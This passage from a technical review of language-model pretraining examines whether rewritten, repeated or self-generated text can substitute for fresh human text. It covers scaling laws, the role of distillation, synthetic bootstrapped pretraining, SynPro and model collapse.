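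Rewriting can also help by cleaning up bad text. When *BeyondWeb* replaced low-quality web pages in a mixture with rewrites of low-quality pages, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 48.6%. But rewriting pages that were already good gave 49.2%, so removing menus and broken sentences cannot fully explain why rewriting helps.

The case for explicit links is the least certain. Yang and colleagues found that simple paraphrases of their 265 texts improved accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph's passages, but they stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrase, a twelfth of what EntiGraph produced. Kim and colleagues describe a later experiment on the same texts by Suhas Kotha and others, who used the prompts from *Rephrasing the Web* to make 840 million tokens. Accuracy improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from repeating the originals. If those are percentage points, rephrasing almost matched EntiGraph's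 gain of 16.7, though it used nearly twice as many tokens. The two studies also started from different versions of Llama. Yang and colleagues had deliberately left out the question-and-answer prompt from *Rephrasing the Web*. Questions can also state links, so this comparison may not separate the effect of links from the effect of wording.

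## Whether the gain comes from the text or from the model that rewrites it

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the passages in Kim and colleagues' megadocs, and it was trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens it was rewriting. Part of the gain could therefore come from distillation, and if all of it does, the third premise fails.

A rewriter can pass on outside knowledge without adding facts. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, trained on 11 trillion tokens, and its writing reflects what it learned from them about how people explain things, lay out a table or finish a calculation. The data processing inequality therefore does not limit its rewrites to the information in the source corpus, and checking that each rewrite is faithful to its source does not remove the outside knowledge. *Rephrasing the Web* and *BeyondWeb* found little benefit from very large rewriters, but this does not rule out outside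 knowledge as a source of the gain, because even a small rewriter may have trained on trillions of tokens.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A clean test needs a fixed corpus and a rewriter that is trained only on that corpus and is no larger than the model that will learn from its rewrites. Researchers train one model on the originals and the rewrites together, and another on the originals alone, with as many passes and as good a training method as the originals can support. If the model trained with the rewrites predicts new human text better, the improvement must come from better use of the corpus. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) sets a similar condition, with a fixed amount of human data and no distillation from an existing instruction-following model.

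A model fresh from pretraining continues a text when asked to rewrite it, so it has to learn rewriting from examples, which another model usually writes. Two groups have come close to a test without outside help, but each still relied on a different form of it.

### With a stronger rewriter from outside

Roberts and colleagues first studied the easier case, in which human text is plentiful and the rewriter comes from elsewhere. Roberts and colleagues extended the standard scaling law with two terms:

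L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R,D,T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of tokens in the original corpus. The constant E of the standard law has become a function of R:

E(R) = E0 − λn ln(1 − (1 − ρn)R) − λs ln(ρs + (1 − ρs)R)

This is the loss that an unlimited model would still have on the test text after learning its training mixture perfectly. The formula divides the test text into a part the originals cover better and a part the rewrites cover better. λn and λs reflect the sizes of the two parts, and ρn and ρs measure how well the other source covers each. Adding rewrites raises the loss on the first part and lowers it on the second, so the best share of rewrites can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

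The last term is a penalty for repetition:

F(R,D,T) = P(1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

The number of passes over the originals is (1 − R)D/T. The penalty is zero up to one pass and grows with each further pass, but rewrites reduce it.

Rewriting also uses computation. A rewriter with Nr parameters needs about 2Nr operations per token to read the source and 2Nr more to write the new version, so the total is

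C = 6ND + 4 × Nr × R × D

The formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. For a model with 0.55 billion parameters, training on a token takes 3.3 billion operations, while SmolLM2 uses 6.8 billion to generate one. Generating a rewritten token and training on it therefore takes about three times as much compute as training on a human one. For a model with 22 billion parameters, it takes only 5% more.

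Rewrites take relatively less compute to produce as budgets grow, which explains why their best share of the training data rises from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. The benefit of rewrites hardly changes with scale. When Roberts and colleagues subtracted the loss for human text alone at each budget, the remaining gains fell almost on a single curve across a 3,333-fold range of compute.

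They trained four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, using different mixes of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and SmolLM2's rewrites. They tested the models on Paloma, which covers 16 sources of text. The model trained on 32% rewrites averaged 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 0.988 for half rewrites, 1.052 for rewrites alone and 1.061 for human text alone. The law, fitted only to runs with up to a thirty-third of the compute, had predicted the 32% result to within 1.1%.

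That model also predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than its rewriter did, after about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. A rewriter's own score is therefore no ceiling for the models that learn from it. But this says little about distillation, as a few of the sources show:

| Test text (bits per byte) | Human text only | 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
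| RedPajama, a mixed web corpus | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4, ordinary web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The model trained on human text alone already beat the rewriter on six sources, so the rewrites account for only four of the ten wins. It also had 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter. The rewriter is the version of SmolLM2 tuned to follow instructions, which predicts raw text less well than the untuned version. The 22-billion-parameter model beat the untuned version on only three sources.

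About a third of the average improvement comes from programming languages. On the eight sources of encyclopedia, news, academic and general web text, the average improvement is less than 0.01. SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of code and mathematics that FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks. For those two subjects, the best share of rewrites rises to 100%, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model learns them more easily through SmolLM2 (that is, by distillation) than from FineWeb-Edu itself.

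The fitted constants support the same conclusion. E(R) is 0.806 without rewrites, 0.730 when they make up a tenth of the data, and 0.723 when they make up a third, so the first tenth brings over 90% of the gain seen at a third. We would expect this if the rewrites supplied a little of something the originals hardly contained. However, one result doesn't fit this account. Across the 16 sources, the best share of rewrites did not correlate with how strong the rewriter was on each source.

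### With a rewriter trained on the same 5 billion tokens

The second half of the study comes much closer to the clean test. Roberts and colleagues fixed a corpus of 5 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and dropped every page collected in 2023 or later, to limit how much of the text language models had written. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the corpus. Each rewriter then produced several versions of each page as FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical problems.

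The 192 runs tested each model with six shares of rewrites in the training data and with compute budgets equal to 3 to 24 passes over the originals. The best mixture beat the best run on human text alone at every model size. The best share of rewrites again rose with the budget, from 13% to 71% for the largest model.

The fitted law shows where the advantage comes from. Rewriting now costs two thirds as much as training, because the two models are the same size. At the largest budget, a mixture with 71% rewrites therefore consists of about 58 billion tokens of rewrites and 4.7 passes over the originals. The table works out each term for the 3-billion-parameter model:

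| Part of the loss (bits per byte) | 24 passes over the originals | 71% rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| E(R), including the model-size term | 1.078 | 1.127 |
| Data term | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.400 | 0.005 |
| Predicted total | 1.508 | 1.171 |
| Measured | 1.512 | about 1.165 |

At this share, the rewrites make E(R) worse, but they still lower the overall loss because they almost eliminate the penalty for repetition. A sensible developer would not make 24 passes over the originals, though. The law predicts a loss of about 1.23 after three passes, so the real advantage is nearer 0.06 than 0.35, and the mixture used eight times as much compute to get it.

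Training without rewrites might also achieve some of that 0.06, for example with the stronger penalty on large parameter values that Kim and colleagues used. Roberts and colleagues took their training settings from a search on a small model with fresh text, and those settings may not suit many passes over the same pages.

Rewrites were less useful for answering questions. The largest model did better when trained on human text alone at budgets of up to six passes, and the models with 837 million and 1 billion parameters did so at up to nine. The smallest model did better on human text alone at every budget but one. One plausible reason is that small models get facts wrong when they rewrite text, which matters more for questions that test factual knowledge.

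The rewritten samples contain many mistakes. In one mathematical problem, the 1-billion-parameter rewriter gives 62 × 5 as 252, then 252 × 5 as 258. Yet models trained on mixtures with such rewrites scored better on mathematics than models trained on human text alone, at every budget. The test measured how well the models predicted the text of correct answers, so they may have learned what a worked solution looks like without getting better at arithmetic.

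### The 7 million outside tokens

Roberts and colleagues taught the rewriters their task with 4,000 rewrites of 1,000 pages by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, so the rewriters did not learn what a worked solution looks like from the corpus alone. These examples total 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the corpus, which is too little to teach many facts about the world. But it is enough to show a small model how a strong one sets out a FAQ or solves a problem step by step, and the models trained only on human text never saw those examples. A simple control would be to add the 7 million tokens to those models' training text as well.

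Another experiment in the paper shows that this teaching stage can matter. The researchers taught the 1-billion-parameter rewriter with the longer procedure used by SmolLM2's developers, which also trains the model on preferences between answers. Models trained on its rewrites had a lower loss in all 15 runs, by 0.046 on average. Programming languages and RedPajama accounted for 80% of that improvement, and the loss rose on half of the 16 sources. Teaching a model to rewrite can therefore add knowledge of code, even when the rewriter's pretraining text stays the same.

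The size of the rewriter mattered less. When a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best mixture of original text and rewrites at each budget, switching to a 3-billion-parameter rewriter closed at most 22% of the gap between the two model sizes. When it trained on rewrites alone, the switch closed up to 52%. All these rewriters had trained on the same 5 billion tokens, so a larger model can evidently pass on some of what it learned from a shared corpus, but this matters less when the mixture includes original text.

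The choice of corpus may matter more than any of this. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a stronger web corpus, the best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, and the gain fell from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte. They ran this comparison only on small models and did not count the compute used for rewriting. DCLM alone beat FineWeb-Edu in every matched pair of runs. Much of the benefit on FineWeb-Edu may therefore come from filling gaps that better-selected human text would not have.

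### Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, avoided outside examples altogether. Their starting point was that ordinary pretraining treats every document as independent, although a corpus may contain both a research paper and the code that implements it. The method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the corpus. The researchers kept pairs above a set similarity and discarded those that shared a run of 13 tokens, so that the model could not simply learn to copy.
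2. Starting from a model already pretrained on the corpus, train it to predict the second document of each pair from the first.
3. Give this model documents from the corpus and have it write a new related document for each, then train a fresh model on the originals and the new documents together.

The model gets no instructions on how to rewrite a text. From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it produced an essay on espresso machines and a promotional piece that compared the city with New York. The post had praised Caffe Calabria and complained about the baristas at Café Lestat, but the promotional piece called Café Lestat the stand-out.

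Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 billion parameters on text from DCLM. In the smaller experiment, all the models trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline made 20 passes over 10 billion tokens, and an "oracle" had 200 billion different tokens. The bootstrapped model trained once on 75 billion synthetic tokens and made 12.5 passes over the same 10 billion originals. The larger experiment trained models on a trillion tokens, using 50 billion original tokens and 125 billion synthetic ones. Its oracle had only 482 billion different tokens, because the researchers had no more.

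| Measure | 10 billion originals: bootstrapped | 10 billion: oracle | 50 billion originals: bootstrapped | 50 billion: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in average question accuracy (points) | 2.32 | 5.54 | 0.84 | 1.73 |
| Fall in perplexity on web text | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Fall in perplexity on stories | 0.85 | 1.86 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

All gains are measured against the repeated text. On questions, the method recovered 42% of the oracle's gain in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. This is substantial for a corpus where prompted rewrites had helped Roberts and colleagues very little, though they had enough human text that they did not need to repeat any.

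The perplexity figures are less encouraging. On web text and stories, the bootstrapped model's share of the oracle's gain fell from about half to about a sixth as the corpus grew. But on a third perplexity test, of exam questions, the bootstrapped model did slightly better than the oracle. All the differences in the larger experiment are small, and individual scores are noisy. In a check where two models should have performed almost equally, their scores on one benchmark differed by five points, although their averages differed by less than 0.1.

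The comparison also favours the method in one respect, because it matches the number of training tokens but doesn't count the compute used to write the new documents. Developers could instead use extra compute to train a larger model. A model with 6 billion parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens with repetition, gained 2.69 points on the questions, slightly more than the bootstrapped model did.

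The outside help came from a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turned documents into vectors so that software could find related pairs. It had learned from other data which documents belong together, though it wrote none of the training text. Yang and colleagues argue that the method only needs to decide roughly whether two documents are related. They propose using the pretrained model's own internal activations for this, which would remove the dependence on a separate model.

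### How a model can learn from its own rewrites

The data processing inequality applies to a rewriter trained only on the corpus, so its rewrites add no information about the world. They can still help, because a model can often do more with a document in front of it than from memory.

Suppose the sentence "Mira Holt wrote the harbour report" appears once in a corpus. A model that trains on it from left to right practises predicting the report from the name. It may still fail when someone asks who wrote the harbour report, because models that learn "A is B" often cannot recall that B is A. But even a small model, given the sentence in its prompt, can rewrite it as "The harbour report is by Mira Holt." Training on the new sentence gives practice in the other direction. The fact was already in the corpus, but the rewriter's computation has put it into a form that the next model can learn from.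 Epiplexity is meant to measure this kind of change.

The document in front of the model is essential. Suppose a model generates texts x from its own distribution p(x), with no source document, and then trains on them. The average direction in which training changes its parameters is

Σ p(x) ∇ ln p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

Training a model on its own samples teaches it nothing on average, because it already assigns those texts the probabilities with which it generates them. A rewriter instead samples from p(x | document), with the source document in its context. Any gain from training the model on these rewrites comes only from what it can work out with the documents in context that its weights don't already reflect.

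Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their method. Suppose that two related documents d1 and d2 both express some underlying concept c, such as a particular type of neural network. Then

P(d2 | d1) = Σ P(d2 | c) P(c | d1), summed over all concepts c

To predict the second document well, the model has to work out from the first which concept they share. Ordinary pretraining on separate documents never requires this. The new documents pass what the model learned from the pairs to the next model. This is much like distillation, except that the teacher has seen only the same corpus. The paper attributes the benefit to a weakness of transformers and acknowledges that a better architecture might connect related documents without synthetic text.

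New wordings also make memorisation harder, as the repetition penalty suggests, which probably explains how rewrites containing errors can still help. Yang and colleagues used a language model to check samples and found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 8.7% from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The next model learns some of these errors. Both groups kept original text in their best mixtures, and neither tested what happens when the new model does the next round of rewriting.

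### How far the third premise is established

Distillation does not explain the whole gain. Two methods improved models with up to 3 billion parameters even though the rewriter had trained on the same corpus and was no larger than the model trained on its output. The outside help was small, consisting of 4,000 sample rewrites in one study and a tool for matching documents in the other, and it would be surprising if this accounted for all of the improvement.

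No experiment has tested the premise in its strict form, with no outside knowledge at all, because none has removed both kinds of help. Neither group compared its method with the strongest known way of training on repeated text. The remaining gains are smaller than the headline results for rewriting. The 22-billion-parameter model improved because of an outside rewriter, mostly on material that the rewriter had learned but the corpus lacked.

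The larger gap between these tests and the training of leading models is scale. The biggest corpus in the tests had 50 billion tokens. Kimi K2's was about 300 times as large, and K2 has over 300 times as many parameters as the biggest model that learned from a same-size rewriter. The experiments imitate the position of a leading developer, which may find no outside rewriter that knows much its own corpus lacks. The factual errors became rarer with more data, so a larger rewriter might do better. But a larger corpus also leaves less to gain, as the oracle's shrinking advantage shows. Yang and colleagues could not fit a scaling law to their method from two corpus sizes. Small models may write text too incoherent for testing the method at low compute, and each new corpus size requires repeating the pairing and tuning, then generating billions of tokens.

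## What a repeated or rewritten token is worth beside a fresh one

Repeating the original text needs no rewriter and adds no errors, so it is the baseline for any rewriting method. A developer with compute to spare should rewrite text only if a model learns more from the rewrites than from further passes over the originals.

In this section's formulas, D is the number of fresh tokens in the corpus, N is the number of parameters, and r is the number of derived tokens per fresh token. Four passes over a corpus give r = 3, because the first pass is fresh.

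### The four-epoch rule

A common rule of thumb is that up to four passes over a corpus are nearly as good as fresh text. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than 400 training runs. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

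They described the value of repeats with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

effective data = D × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

Early repeats count almost in full, and later ones count for less and less. Repeats can add at most R* times the size of the corpus, and the fitted value of R* was about 15. For a corpus of 12 billion tokens, three extra passes would be worth about 33 billion fresh tokens, and unlimited passes would be worth about 180 billion.

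In this formula, extra passes can stop helping but can't make the model worse. Real models do get worse if they train on the same text for long enough, and Muennighoff and colleagues note that their formula badly underestimates the loss of such models, for example after 44 passes.

### When another pass does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeat as if it were fresh and then add a penalty for overfitting:

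L = E + A/N^a + B/(D(1 + r))^b + P × r × N/D

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per fresh token, since a large model can more easily memorise a small corpus. P is a constant that depends on the training method. In runs with more than one pass, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with three more constants explained 99%, and in that version each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

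The two formulas also give different model sizes and numbers of passes. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the older one gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the newer one a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model had a lower perplexity, 17.73 against 19.34. They attribute the older formula's result to its single-pass curve, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from the Chinchilla data and which explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-pass runs. With a curve fitted to those runs, the older formula also gives larger models and fewer passes.

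Both of these studies infer the value of a repeat from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it by training models of the same size on different amounts of fresh text and finding which amount gave the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. At the other extreme, 21 of the 80 repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse than that single pass. Compared with an equal number of fresh tokens, repetition raised the loss by roughly

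0.0203 × (r × N/D)^1.07 bits per byte

For a model with 300 million parameters and a billion fresh tokens, that comes to 0.018 after four passes and 0.10 after sixteen.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition than smaller ones. Chai and Xiong show that the answer depends on whether the corpus grows with the model. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes through the data fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 on web text.

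Repeating each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of making complete passes through it, raised the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also did more harm with code than with books.

### Better training on repeated text

Much of the harm from repetition depends on weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With this penalty, a model can fit a quirk of the training text only if it keeps recurring. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but made models worse when they were trained on the data only once.

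Kim and colleagues trained models on repeated passes over 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each. With up to 32 times as much weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below that limit. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of such models was 3.34, or 3.27 when each was allowed to overfit somewhat more.

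Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight of them and kept 83% of the gain. In a separate test on mathematical text, several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens and then averaged did better than ordinary training on 73 billion.

Few studies of rewriting use a baseline this strong, so some of the gains they report over repetition would probably shrink against it.

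### Token effectiveness

Qin and colleagues put repeats and paraphrases into the same formula, which makes them easier to compare:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD')^b

D' is the number of derived tokens, so r = D'/D. The token effectiveness η is how much one of them is worth in fresh tokens, on average:

η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*))

R* is again the saturation ceiling, but here it varies with the model and the corpus:

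R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

They fitted the constants to models with 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from the Dolma-3 corpus. SmolLM2-1.7B generated the paraphrases, up to 16 for each document.

| Derived data | ln K | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 10.93 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Paraphrases | 30.50 | −1.52 | −1.30 |

Take a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 per parameter. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00 and that of 600 million is 20.21, so

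repeats: ln R* = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38, and R* = 4.0

paraphrases: ln R* = 30.50 − 4.55 − 26.28 = −0.33, and R* = 0.72

Unlimited repetition is therefore worth at most about 48 billion further fresh tokens, and unlimited paraphrasing less than 9 billion.

| Derived tokens | Fresh-token value as repeats | Fresh-token value as paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
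| 36 billion | 25.3 billion | 8.5 billion |
| 84 billion | 39.6 billion | 8.6 billion |
| No limit | 48 billion | 8.6 billion |

One pass over the fresh text gives a predicted loss of 2.71. Unlimited repeats would lower it to 2.36, and unlimited paraphrases to 2.56.

This comparison seems to count against rewriting, but its paraphrase runs used each original and each paraphrase only once. Most successful uses of rewrites combine them with several passes over the originals, and Qin and colleagues did not test that combination. The formula also ignores the compute needed to write the paraphrases, and including it would make them look worse.

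### A larger model or a larger corpus

The ceiling falls quickly if the corpus grows in step with the model. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the constants give these values:

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Ceiling for repeats | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 13.6 | 35 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

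The last row is an extrapolation to a model almost twelve times larger than any in the study. Qin and colleagues use it to project that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters.

However, the formula attributes this decline to the corpus rather than the model. Collecting the powers of D and N gives

repeats: R* is proportional to D^−0.42 × N^0.01

paraphrases: R* is proportional to D^−1.52 × N^0.22

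When the corpus is fixed at 12 billion tokens and the model grows from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, the ceiling for repeats stays at about 4, while the ceiling for paraphrases rises from 0.72 to 1.2. A large corpus plausibly already states most things in several ways, so another wording adds little. The projection therefore applies to a 7-billion-parameter model with plenty of text, and a developer with a large model and a small corpus could still gain from paraphrases.

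The formula is also unreliable when text is very scarce. For a 300-million-parameter model and 200 million tokens of text, it gives a paraphrase ceiling of about 300, which is too high to check with 16 paraphrases per document.

The numbers below show, for each of the four studies on repetition, how many passes it takes before the average repeated token is worth only half as much as a fresh one. They are for a model with 600 million parameters and follow from the studies' published constants.

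| Study | 3 billion fresh tokens | 12 billion fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 25 passes | 25 passes |
| Lovelace and colleagues, usual weight decay | 9 | 11 |
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 6 | 10 |
| Qin and colleagues, tuned weight decay | 12 | 7 |

The three 2026 studies all find far less value in repeated text than the 2023 formula predicts, and their estimates roughly agree at 12 billion tokens. With more text, two of them find that the corpus can usefully be repeated more times, while the third finds that it can be repeated fewer times. Some of these figures are extrapolations. For example, the largest model behind Chai and Xiong's formula had 361 million parameters.

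Chai and Xiong question the method of inferring values from a fitted formula, because where the loss curve is almost flat, an error of a few thousandths in the fitted loss greatly changes the inferred number of fresh tokens. Their own trend disappeared when they used a fitted formula instead of reading values off measured runs. This is a good reason to doubt the decline that Qin and colleagues report, at least for repeats, but it isn't conclusive. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for their runs, as a careful developer would, while Chai and Xiong used none.

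### Do rewrites still help large models?

The projection for 7 billion parameters seems to conflict with a later result from Roberts and colleagues, whose 22-billion-parameter model improved when rewrites made up 32% of its training text. Both groups used SmolLM2-1.7B to rewrite text, but their experiments differ in most other ways.

| | Qin and colleagues | Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
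| Largest model trained | 600 million parameters | 22 billion parameters |
| Human text | Dolma-3 | FineWeb-Edu |
| Test text | Held-out Dolma-3 | 16 sources, including code |
| Use of rewrites | Added to a fixed amount of human text | Replaced part of the human text |
| Compute for rewriting | Not counted | Counted |

Replacing human text with rewrites is the harder test, since a rewritten token must be worth at least as much as the fresh token it replaces. The 22-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion human tokens and 24 billion rewritten ones. According to the formula from Qin and colleagues, those rewrites should have been worth only about 8 billion fresh tokens. The swap should therefore have raised the loss by roughly 0.01 bits per byte, but the average loss fell by 0.078.

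The choice of test text explains most of this. Held-out Dolma-3 covers the same subjects as the training text, so testing on it captures little of the knowledge a rewriter adds about other subjects. Much of the 22-billion-parameter model's gain came from code, which FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks but SmolLM2 was trained on, while general text improved by less than 0.01 on average. A change that small is weak evidence against a formula that predicts a penalty of 0.01.

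The two results are therefore compatible. A large model with plenty of text can gain from rewrites that fill gaps in its corpus, yet gain almost nothing from rewording what the corpus already covers. The projection itself remains untested, because nobody has added paraphrases to a fixed corpus for a model with 7 billion parameters or more and tested it on held-out text from the same corpus.

SynthLLM combines concepts from several web documents into new training questions. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that gains from this data also levelled off, near 300 billion synthetic tokens. The plateau point depends on the model, corpus and rewriter. In the worked example above, paraphrases are nearly exhausted after 36 billion tokens.

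### When synthetic text beat fresh text

The most striking result in favour of rewriting comes from SynPro, Yu and Xiong's method. They compared models trained on a small human corpus and its rewrites with models trained on the same total number of tokens of fresh human text.

| | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tokens available to SynPro | 0.8 billion | 2.2 billion | 4 billion |
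| Total training tokens, SynPro and fresh text | 48 billion | 56.8 billion | 69.9 billion |
| Accuracy with repetition | 46.8% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy with SynPro | 50.3% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy with fresh text | 51.2% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

At the two larger model sizes, SynPro did slightly better than training on fresh text while using about a twentieth as much human writing. By this measure, the 2-billion-parameter model got the equivalent of 70 billion more fresh tokens from a corpus of 4 billion, a gain of 17 times the corpus. The formula from Qin and colleagues allows a gain of at most 5 times the corpus from paraphrases. The two studies agree much more closely on repetition, where the measured gain was 4.5 times the corpus and the formula predicts 5.4 times.

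SynPro's rewriter was OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which Yu and Xiong trained further by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for rewrites that were high in quality, faithful to the source and influential, meaning useful to the model being trained on them. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and had it write new versions. With the full method, the 400-million-parameter model closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, compared with 39% without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of question-and-answer rewrites that were faithful from 35% to 96%.

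The accuracy figures are averages over nine multiple-choice tests, and the individual results are uneven. At 2 billion parameters, SynPro scored 5.6 points higher than fresh text on a set of common-sense questions and 3.4 points higher on difficult science questions. But it scored 2.6 points lower on predicting how everyday situations continue, and more than 2 points lower on each of two other tests. This suggests that the format of the rewrites, many of which were questions with answers, contributed to SynPro's higher average.

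The influence reward may have strengthened this effect. A rewrite scored well if training the model on FLAN, a collection of human-made exercises in following instructions, made the rewrite easier to predict. This probably favours text that resembles an exercise. The reward explains only part of the gain, because removing it lowered average accuracy at 400 million parameters from 50.3% to 49.1%, still well above the accuracy with repeated text.

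SynPro also improved the prediction of ordinary text. At 1.1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out web pages was 2.77, compared with 2.86 with repetition. Yu and Xiong don't report this loss for the model trained on fresh text, so their evidence that rewrites can beat fresh text comes only from question answering. They also didn't compare SynPro with the heavy weight decay and averaging that Kim and colleagues used to improve repetition.

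SynPro's gains require extra compute. For the same number of training tokens, it took about five times as many GPU hours as repetition at 400 million parameters and 2.6 times as many at 1.1 billion. This ratio should keep falling as the trained models grow, because the rewriter stays the same size.

Yu and Xiong also replaced OLMo2 with their own 400-million-parameter model, which they had trained on the repeated human text. They taught it to follow instructions with FLAN, then turned it into the rewriter. Accuracy was 49.8%, half a point below the result with OLMo2, so most of the gain did not depend on a rewriter with outside pretraining. Outside knowledge still entered through FLAN and through the models that scored the rewrites, one of which was trained to judge faithfulness on 10,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

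## Models trained on their own output, with and without an outside check

Most experiments with rewritten text stop after one round, in which a rewriter produces new versions of a corpus and a model learns from them. A developer could continue by having that model write the training text for the next one, and so on. The models can then degrade, which is called model collapse, and this usually affects rare content first.

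### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences, and only one of them says that Mira Holt wrote the harbour report. A model learns the frequency of every sentence perfectly, then writes a new corpus of 10,000 sentences by random sampling. On average the new corpus contains the fact once, but the chance that it contains no copy at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

In that case the next model gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.

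Let q_t be the chance that a fact with one copy is gone after t generations. The number of copies in the next corpus is close to a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and each copy then has its own chance of dying out. Therefore

q_(t+1) = e^(q_t − 1), starting from q_0 = 0

| Generations | Chance that a fact with one copy is gone | With ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
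| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The last column also applies if the fact has one copy but every model writes 100,000 sentences instead of 10,000. Larger samples delay the loss but don't prevent it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that copies of a single item eventually fill the whole dataset, and that each item's chance of being that item equals its original share. The harbour report therefore has a 99.99% chance of eventually disappearing, even though every model in the chain learned its training data perfectly.

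### Replacing the corpus or adding to it

The same paper was the first prominent demonstration of collapse in language models. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each 64-token block of the training set for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the resulting dataset, which was the same size as the original. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test articles. Later generations trained without any original data did worse by 20 to 28 points. The Science News article *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* reports that by the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbits.

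Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation reduced the damage to a minor loss. The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the main result worse because it looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out rare ones.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers normally keep their old data. They trained a series of small language models from scratch, the first on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, loss rose with every generation. By the eighth, a model with 125 million parameters produced phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers instead added each model's output to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell at every model size they tried.

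They explain the difference with linear regression. Each generation fits a line to data produced by the previous fit plus new random noise. If the data accumulate, batch i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as much as it would if the batch were used alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the added error stays bounded however many generations there are.

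| Generation | Newest batch only | Newest model writes a dataset as large as the accumulated one | All batches, including the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
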